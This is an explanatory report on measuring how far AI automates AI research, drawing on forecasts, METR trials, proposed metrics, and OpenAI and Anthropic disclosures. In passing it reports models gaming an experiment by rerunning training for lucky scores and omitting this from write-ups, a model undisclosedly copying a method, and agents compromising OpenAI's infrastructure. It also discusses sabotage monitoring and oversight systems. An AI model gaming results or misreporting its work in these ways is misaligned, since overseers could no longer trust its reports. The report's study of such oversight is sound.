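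In March 2025, the nonprofit METR asked for that information in its *Response to Request for Information*, a comment on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy. METR urged the government to measure research automation inside the leading developers. It suggested that they report, for example, the ratio of their research spending on computing to their spending on staff. METR thought a rising ratio would give early warning of faster AI research. It also wanted to add questions on automation to existing federal surveys, including one that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks.

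The spending ratio would be easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a developer keeps its research payroll at $1 billion while its research computing budget rises from $4 billion to $9 billion. AI agents might be doing work the company would otherwise have hired people to do, or the company might have paid for a much larger training run.

The two forecasts that came to define the debate appeared the following month. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario of about 50 pages. Kokotajlo later told Lawfare that each step in it is the writers' best guess at what would happen next. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with earlier inventions that took decades to change how people worked.

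In July 2025 people from both camps attended the workshop that Toner and colleagues later wrote up. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*, and drafted a joint statement. This became the essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published on 12 November 2025.

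The essay has eleven points of agreement. Both sides would require developers to be open about their safety measures, have independent auditors test models during and after training, and strengthen protection for whistleblowers. They want governments to employ people with the technical knowledge to follow the industry, and they want the public to learn quickly about capability trends, safety incidents and methods of controlling models. They also agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

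However, the essay does not call for companies to report AI's share of their research or the resulting speedup, and it proposes no threshold or timetable. Its signatories support the principle behind such reports but have not endorsed a particular design. Two months later, Toner and colleagues explicitly connected that principle to AI research automation when they listed ways for governments to get better data on it.

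### Fast gains inside companies, slow change outside

Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do all of AI research. Until then, the work that still requires people limits the gains. A member of the AI Futures Project, commenting on one of Ball's essays in February 2026, put the overall research speedup at less than 50%. In the explosive scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, a speedup of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, as AI takes over the remaining tasks. Much of this acceleration could happen before outsiders notice.

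This group does not expect all of this to happen by 2027. In November 2025, their median dates for AI that could do virtually everything people can, at least as well and more cheaply, were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Some people in the industry expect full automation of AI research sooner. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

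Narayanan and Kapoor expect the main delays to come after a model is built. A company has to turn the model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to adapt to it, which can take decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work well. Reorganising factories to take advantage of electric power took about 40 years. Similarly, an AI system might suggest a new drug in an afternoon, but testing it on patients could still take more than ten years.

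They also doubt that faster coding raises productivity as much as it seems to. Narayanan estimated in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that coding and debugging had made up about a third of software engineering. The rest included deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. By Amdahl's law, even if coding and debugging took no time, the whole job would be only 1.5 times as fast.

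In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan considered it achievable in the lab but still denied that it would suddenly put people out of work. The two sides now seem to disagree more about what would happen after AI automated its own development than about whether it could do so.

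Each side has its own reason to want better information. If Kokotajlo is right, the clearest warning will come from inside the companies, perhaps when there is little time left to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor think people put too much effort into predictions and too little into measuring what is happening now. They also acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement occurs, so reports on research automation would help test it.

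### Evidence that would favour each side

The following table applies the two models to several things that companies could report or governments could measure.

| Evidence | Would favour fast change | Would favour slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that staff delegate to AI | AI moves from coding to choosing research directions | AI stays mostly with tasks whose results are easy to check |
| Work left for human researchers | It shrinks with each new model | New kinds of work keep appearing |
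| Yearly gains in training efficiency | They grow as AI does more research | They stay level or shrink |
| Data needed to learn a new field | Each generation needs much less | Every field still needs costly data and trial and error |
| Use outside AI companies | New abilities quickly change other industries | Abilities improve but working practices change slowly |

Efficiency gains are perhaps the most useful of these for judging research speed. Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that human-led research makes a company's use of computing power about four times as efficient each year. If ten times as many researchers, most of them automated, produced ten times the gains, the annual improvement would be fortyfold. Ball thinks this is unlikely, and automation might instead double the improvement to eightfold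 or raise it by a fifth to 4.8-fold.

A government that received this figure regularly would almost certainly notice a jump from 4 to 40. A rise from 4 to 4.8 would be much harder to interpret, because the company might also have bought more chips for experiments or had an unusually good year.

Even the fortyfold figure would not settle the wider argument. It would strongly support Kokotajlo's view of what happens inside AI companies, but Narayanan could accept it and still expect hospitals and factories to change slowly. Slow adoption today is also weak evidence against Kokotajlo. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his group, the AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, and they could be right about that even if today's AI spreads slowly.

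Officials would learn even less from a company's announcement that its AI had built its own successor. Narayanan points out that the announcement could mean the AI had tried thousands of small changes and kept the ones that worked, which automated software has done for years. It could also mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the worldwide research community. Officials would need to know which tasks the AI did and what people still had to do.

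### Could better data settle the dispute?

Toner and colleagues doubt that data could settle in advance whether progress will be fast or slow. For example, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard at the time of the workshop. Someone expecting slow progress could see this as evidence of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up.

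The same problem arises when AI takes over a growing share of research tasks. People who expect fast change think each newly automated task will help automate the next. Sceptics can reply that companies are automating the easiest tasks first, so rapid progress now only means reaching the hard ones sooner. Both views are reasonable, and a steady rise in the share of tasks automated would not show which is correct.

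Another difficulty is that the two models predict similar figures for the period before full automation. Both allow for heavy use of AI and a modest research speedup, so a report that AI was making research 40% faster would be consistent with either. The figures might not clearly diverge until AI was close to taking over the remaining work, when a government would have the least time to act.

Existing figures can be interpreted in conflicting ways. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This looks like strong evidence of automation, but it is much weaker evidence of faster research if coding was never the main constraint. Measurements of overall progress have also conflicted. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted that Anthropic's tests suggested its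 Mythos models were on a faster trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup (IFP).

Regular reports could still narrow the disagreement. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI advances from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing ideas. Several years of comparable reports would show that progression better than any single percentage. Toner and colleagues also recommend studying whether models are learning new tasks from less data, which would help show how far skill at AI research carries over to other fields.

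The evidence would be more convincing if each side said beforehand what would change its mind. Kapoor and colleagues promised to keep working on measures that could distinguish between the two sides' forecasts. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalled an interview in which Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That test concerns a product in ordinary use, so reports on companies' internal research alone might never persuade him. Governments would also need the kind of economic surveys that METR proposed.

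### Disagreements over how to get the information

People who agree on transparency do not all agree that these reports should be compulsory. Some workshop participants with government experience said AI companies were quite willing to share information informally. They worried that a legal duty would give company lawyers more control over what officials heard, and that a fixed list of questions would soon be out of date.

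IFP also opposes legally requiring companies to publish data on research automation, although it wants them to release a great deal of it. It would require public disclosure only on matters such as risk management, and rely on companies to return to the more open publishing habits of 2020 to 2022. This seems optimistic because, as Toner and colleagues note, companies have reasons to share selectively, for example to attract investment.

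Ball favours a larger role for private organisations. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), he opposed government safety standards for now because he doubted that officials could design good ones. He wanted independent private bodies to verify companies' safety claims and report to the government on the effects of automated AI research. Insurers might require companies to accept this verification. Ball disclosed that he advised an AI insurance start-up and held a small stake in it.

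Others think periodic reports would reveal too little and arrive too late. According to VentureBeat (2025), Kokotajlo tentatively endorsed a 2025 Senate bill that offered developers protection from lawsuits in return for disclosure, but he objected that companies could opt out, redact too much, and wait 30 days before publishing. Delays matter more if progress accelerates. Even in Ball's cautious scenario, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months, so a quarterly report might describe a model the company had already replaced.

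Some proposals go well beyond reporting. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* considers who should have real-time access to data centres, as part of a deal between the United States and China that both countries could verify. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for opening up AI research as a whole. Outside evaluators currently have to justify each piece of information they want to publish, so companies can dispute each one.

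Someone who expects slow change could object that governments should not give internal research so much attention. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and that policy should focus on deployment. On this view, officials might learn more from studying hospitals and employers than from counting an AI company's automated experiments. But internal use is a form of deployment too, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that unreleased models can harm outsiders directly.

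## Measuring AI's share of research and the speedup it brings

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper that Alan Chan and four co-authors published in March 2026, has the most complete list of what companies could measure to track the automation of AI research. It proposes 14 metrics, grouped by how a company would collect the data. Experimental metrics come from running tests on models, and survey metrics come from asking staff. Operational metrics come from monitoring everyday research, and organisational metrics come from the company's records of people, money, computing power and permissions.

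### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues rate each metric for how feasible it is and how sensitive the information would be.

| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on tests of AI research skills | High | Low |
| Experimental | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Share of planted sabotage that the company's monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
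| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating | High | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | High | Low |
| Survey | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
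| Operational | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operational | Incidents in which AI tried to subvert the research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Division of compute among its uses | Moderate to high | High |
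| Organisational | Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisational | What AI may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Several of these metrics concern oversight more than automation. Chan and colleagues want to track the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing code faster than people can read it, or narrow it by doing some of the checking. The metrics are most useful together. If AI took part in more of the big decisions while more of its work was faulty, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

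The most informative measure of how much research work AI has taken over is probably how researchers spend their time. Software on each researcher's computer would sort what is on the screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing an AI agent or checking its output. Suppose researchers used to spend 40% of their week writing code, and now spend 5% on that and 35% on directing agents. AI has then clearly taken over most of the coding, whatever staff believe about their own productivity. The software would not record thinking done away from the computer, and a change in company priorities can also change how people spend their time. Employees might well object to being monitored.

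To track defects, a company would take a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, it would record any defects, how serious they were, what review the item had received, and whether anyone found the defects before the work went into use. This is fairly straightforward for code. But researchers can reasonably disagree about whether an analysis is defective, and some errors are discovered only much later.

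The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score comes closest to measuring progress itself. If this year's methods need half as much compute as last year's to reach the same score, efficiency has doubled. Companies could make rough estimates from past training runs, though better estimates might require training extra models that they would never use. The measure does not show why efficiency improved. It can also miss a limit on performance, because the compute needed to score 50% may keep falling while nobody can get above 75%.

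Headcount is easy to report but can be misleading. AI may make each researcher more valuable until it can do every task researchers do, so a company could keep hiring while AI took over most of the work.

Staff surveys are the easiest way to learn how much AI speeds up research. A company can ask staff how many hours a week AI saves them, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. But people may overrate a new tool, underrate it once they are used to it, and stop counting a task as part of their job when AI does all of it. METR thought the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, and criticised the survey's sample size and the questions' level of detail and framing.

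### The four metrics for confidential reports

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop a system of confidential reports, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. They name four promising candidates for reporting: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the division of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute.

They do not explain why they chose these four, but their ratings suggest that sensitivity was one reason. Companies with good test scores publish them anyway, to attract customers and recruits. Companies are much less likely to publish how they divide their compute, which would help competitors estimate their resources, or to announce that a model had sabotaged an experiment. A confidential channel is most useful for such information. Sensitivity cannot be the only reason, because compute's share of spending was chosen despite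 being only moderately sensitive, while permission lists are more sensitive and were left out. The spending share may have been chosen because it is easy to produce, since companies already add up their research costs for tax purposes under standard definitions.

High-stakes decisions would include launching a large training run, dividing compute among teams and releasing a model. After each one, the people responsible would fill in a short form saying whether AI had proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. A company could attach the form to the sign-off it already requires for a training run. The answers would show officials whether AI was moving from engineering into strategy. But they would be subjective, and researchers may not want to admit how much of a decision they left to AI.

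For each subversion incident, the company would record what the model tried to do, how much autonomy it had, how staff found out, and how much damage it did or could have done. It would also judge whether the model was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The number of recorded incidents is hard to interpret, because better monitoring raises it and a model that hides its misbehaviour well lowers it.

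For compute, the paper lists seven uses, from pretraining to serving customers, and suggests that a program could label each job on the cluster. A more efficient model would reduce the compute used for internal inference even if it did more work than before. Officials who had both compute figures could also tell whether the spending share was rising because of AI agents or because of larger training runs.

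None of these four metrics measures how fast AI is improving, so a government that collected only these would not know the research speedup. Leaving out the compute-efficiency metric seems a mistake, because it would help and Chan and colleagues rate it as less sensitive than any of the four. They also warn that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened. If a single human task, such as setting the research direction, was slowing down everything else, automating it might barely change the figures but speed up progress dramatically.

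### A list of the tasks in AI research

Reporting AI's share of research requires a list of research tasks. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 American jobs, but its entries are far too general for this purpose. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

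Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) offers a first version of a more specific breakdown. It divides a frontier developer's work into six categories that follow the research cycle, and splits those into more than sixty tasks. The "Run" category, for example, covers monitoring training and test runs, keeping computing clusters healthy, and keeping the service to users reliable. Epoch AI split up a task if AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It described judgement calls, such as whether to scale up a promising training recipe, in particular detail because people disagree about them most.

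Epoch AI rates its tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it and reviews everything. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result.

A company could update these ratings regularly, ask researchers how much AI helps them with each task, or sort its logs of internal AI use into the same categories. So far, the ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, which it describes as quite subjective. Counting automated tasks could also mislead. If AI reached level 5 on 45 of 60 tasks, it would have automated 75% of the list, but the other 15 might take up most of researchers' time.

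The list also describes how people do research today. AI agents may not need to write one another summary memos, and they may make progress in ways that do not appear on the list.

### From faster work to faster progress

Even a perfect figure for AI's share of the work is two calculations away from a figure for the pace of progress. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster and does not affect the other 40%. By Amdahl's law, the whole runs

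1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 1 / 0.46 ≈ 2.2

times as fast. The part that AI does not help with now takes up 87% of the time (0.40 out of 0.46). If AI did its part a hundred times faster instead of ten, the whole would still run only about 2.5 times as fast.

This result describes researchers' labour. Progress also depends on compute, because researchers need experiments to test their ideas. Economists often use a simple formula, called Cobb-Douglas, for output that depends on two inputs:

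pace of progress = labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*).

If labour and compute matter equally, *a* is one half, and the formula takes the square root of each. With four times as much labour and the same compute, the pace is

√4 × √1 = 2,

so a fourfold gain in labour only doubles it. If the labour gain is the 2.2 from the first calculation, progress runs √2.2 ≈ 1.5 times as fast. A tenfold speedup on most of the work has become a 50% speedup in progress.

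The value of *a* is uncertain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses Ryan Greenblatt's suggested exponents of about 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With those exponents, and compute held constant, the pace of research doubles when labour is multiplied by about 3.5.

Kwa estimates that compute is also growing about threefold a year. With an exponent of 0.45, that alone multiplies total research input by about 1.6 each year. In one of his examples, a company gets eight times as much compute over two years while AI raises its researchers' output 3.5 times. Its progress becomes 5.1 times faster, though AI alone would only have doubled it. A government would want to know both numbers, because AI's contribution helps it judge how close the loop of self-improvement is, and the total pace determines how soon the next model arrives.

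### Why code is a poor measure of research

Companies most readily publish figures about code, and the share of code written by AI is the least useful of these. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now spend the day getting AI to produce 90 of those lines and correcting its mistakes. AI would be writing 90% of the code, but the work would be no faster.

AI's share of the code also stops rising once AI writes nearly all of it. According to Kwa, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, and each contributor was producing 2.5 times as much code as before AI. That rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Because AI's share was already above half, it could not have doubled over those months, so anyone who followed only the share would have missed most of the increase in output.

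The amount of code is a better guide, but eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Applying the Cobb-Douglas formula to code and other work, he gets an uplift of √8 ≈ 2.8 for the researcher. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour, this becomes a research speedup of 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8. The estimate of researcher uplift hardly changes if he assumes that code and other work are moderately easier or harder to substitute for each other.

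Amdahl's law does not rule out an uplift of 2.8. It limits a researcher who spends half the time coding to a twofold gain in productivity only if each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, and in that case code output could not have more than doubled either. Because it did, Anthropic's researchers must be using more code for each piece of research. They may be running experiments where they once relied on argument, which would be a real gain, or they may be producing code that adds little.

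Kwa takes seriously the possibility that AI uses more lines to do the same job. In an experiment that METR ran in 2025, developers' code changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Applying the middle of that range to Anthropic reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4. When he also assumes that AI speeds up critical code less than routine code, the uplift falls to about 2. Staff may also write things that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. His central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

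### METR's trials with developers

METR designed its 2025 experiment to measure uplift directly. From February to June, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The result is now out of date, because the tools were several generations older than today's and many participants had little experience with them.

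In August 2025, METR started a follow-up with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, the original developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

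A frontier developer would have the same trouble, probably worse, since its staff depend on AI even more. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. The 2025 trial is still a good reason to be careful with staff surveys, because its participants were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

### What current models can do on their own

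Tests of the models themselves are easier to repeat. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months on METR's original plot. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot with tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

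Even a model with a time horizon of, say, 24 working hours could not necessarily replace a researcher for three days. It would still fail half of tasks of that length, and researchers often have to work without a clear definition of success. METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar weakness when she gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

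Long time horizons are also hard to measure, because doing so requires paying skilled people to spend days on each task. For the version of the test published in January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. The trend also depended somewhat on which tasks METR included.

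Epoch AI has tested whether models can carry out a research project from idea to final result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong one from a recent paper neither model had seen. In that existing method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

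Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only improvements within the rules, the figure was 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

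The models also misrepresented their work. Both repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both recognized in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. A company that reported how many experiments or papers its AI had produced would be counting some that a careful reader would reject.

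Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, so the task no longer tested whether they could invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without disclosing this, but still did not match the original. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. This suggests that models have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. However, the test covers only one method, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. To repeat the test, they will need a new paper each time that is not in the latest models' training data.

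### Estimating the speedup from the trend

Evaluators can also estimate the research speedup without knowing who did which work, by measuring whether models are improving faster than they used to. METR did this with internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main evidence it could publish was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

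The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If total progress has doubled, AI's own contribution would be a speedup of roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times. That is close to the figure Kwa derived from Anthropic's code output in July, but both figures involve a good deal of guesswork.

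METR's estimate included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace, could also explain the scores if only public models were counted. That explanation is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included. A government that tested only released products might therefore have missed the acceleration.

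The result also bears on how much a shortage of compute slows research. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research, compute cannot be as strict a limit as some economists have claimed. He thinks it could still become one later. He also notes that part of the recent gain came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and would have happened with less help from AI.

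### What companies can count, and how they could game it

A company can count compute, spending, staff and lines of code from its own records, but it can only estimate uplift and speedup, because they compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. Even the counted figures can be gamed, since the company has to decide what belongs in each category. The table lists some ways a company could distort each figure without inventing data.

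| Quantity | Counted or estimated | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Division of compute | Counted | Label the work of AI agents as experiments or testing |
| Compute's share of research spending | Counted | Move engineers' salaries between research and product budgets |
| Code written by AI | Counted | Include or leave out code that people heavily edited |
| AI permissions | Counted | Require human approvals that staff give automatically |
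| Subversion incidents | Counted, but only those that staff detect | Define subversion narrowly, or monitor less |
| AI's role in major decisions | Estimated | Say that AI "informed" a decision it effectively made |
| Productivity uplift | Estimated | Survey the teams that use AI most, or least |
| Time horizons and test scores | Counted, but their relevance to real research is an estimate | Train on similar tasks, or test a weaker version of the model |
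| Compute efficiency | Estimated | Choose a benchmark on which progress has been unusually fast or slow |
| Research speedup | Estimated | Choose a convenient starting date or set of models |

An estimate close to a threshold is particularly easy to present favourably. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July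 models was low, but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Chan and colleagues worry that developers will understate automation because they fear government intervention, but a developer trying to impress investors or recruits has a reason to overstate it. The same company could do both, by giving investors figures on its code output and giving regulators its most cautious estimate of the research speedup.

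## What OpenAI and Anthropic have published about AI in their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to publish some of these figures voluntarily. Their posts from June to November 2026 are good evidence of what a mandatory report could contain, since a company would struggle to argue that it cannot collect data it has already published.

### OpenAI's figures for August 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, is based mainly on records of how the company's research staff use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

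The best-known figure in the post is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI added up the time its agents ran in mid-August, converted it into eight-hour days and compared it with the time its staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human time, with many agents running in parallel. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'.

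This figure measures running time, so it is weak evidence of how much the agents got done. If a faster model did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall to 1.55. It is also a total for the whole research organisation, so a few heavy users could account for most of it. In a team of ten, the figure would be 3.1 if nine people each used one agent-workday and the tenth used 22.

AI use at OpenAI is very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, although running the models presumably costs OpenAI less than that. If OpenAI halved its prices, this figure would halve even if nobody changed how they worked. "Researcher" also includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

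OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of task, using Epoch AI's list. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, which are a poor guide to influence, because an agent might write a million tokens to fix a bug and only a few hundred to recommend which model to train next.

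Some of the more persuasive evidence is indirect. OpenAI staff posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding the office hours where it helped researchers troubleshoot their experiments. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had much more computing power by then, so AI does not account for all of the increase.

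OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded at tasks with a clear outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This may be the post's most useful number for planning, because it shows that longer work still depended heavily on human attention.

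OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), from 18 November, added a comparison of agent use with labour costs, a breakdown of how researchers spend their time, and a capability index for the company's models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, so an average success rate would depend mostly on which tasks researchers delegated. The agents' heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

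### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

The September post also contains data on computing power, which a government might find more useful than anything about agents. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, the company confined Astra to research environments with higher security because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

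In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If *A* is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and *B* the allocation to all the others, then

0.172 × *B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9 × *A*.

Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of these GPUs, and the total fell by only about 2%. An official who received figures for Astra alone would have thought research had slowed sharply, when most of the computing power Astra had been using had moved to other models. Any report meant to show the effect of a restriction would need to cover all of a company's models.

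The data cover one week and one kind of training, and a GPU moved to a different model may do less valuable work there. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution. An official also could not have assumed that OpenAI's "reinforcement learning" category meant making the model more capable, because most of the computing power used by Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements.

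The calculation above also shows why companies are nervous about publishing such figures. A competitor can use the percentage changes OpenAI published to work out how the company had divided its GPUs.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. The paper estimates that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

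*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. Separate Claude models then rated the tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

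"Led" means level 4, at which people only supervise. No work reached level 5, which is full automation. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

Work counts as AI-led only when it reaches level 4, so if many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised the share from under 1% to 26% in six months. A large improvement within one level would not change the figure. A government would learn more from the share of work at every level.

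Anthropic can repeat the exercise often and cheaply because Claude is the judge, but Claude also gathered the evidence it rated. If Claude tends to overestimate what AI contributes, the separate judges may well all do so. Human experts could check for this by rating a random sample of the same tasks. Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

According to IT之家, a monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of the agents' actions in August, or over 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic had analysed. A second system, which checks work after the fact, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to a human reviewer. Whether 50 is enough depends on how well the software ranks the transcripts.

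Anthropic also published how it divided its computing power during one week in July. It cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so safety's share does not measure the company's overall effort on safety.

### Code counts and the staff survey

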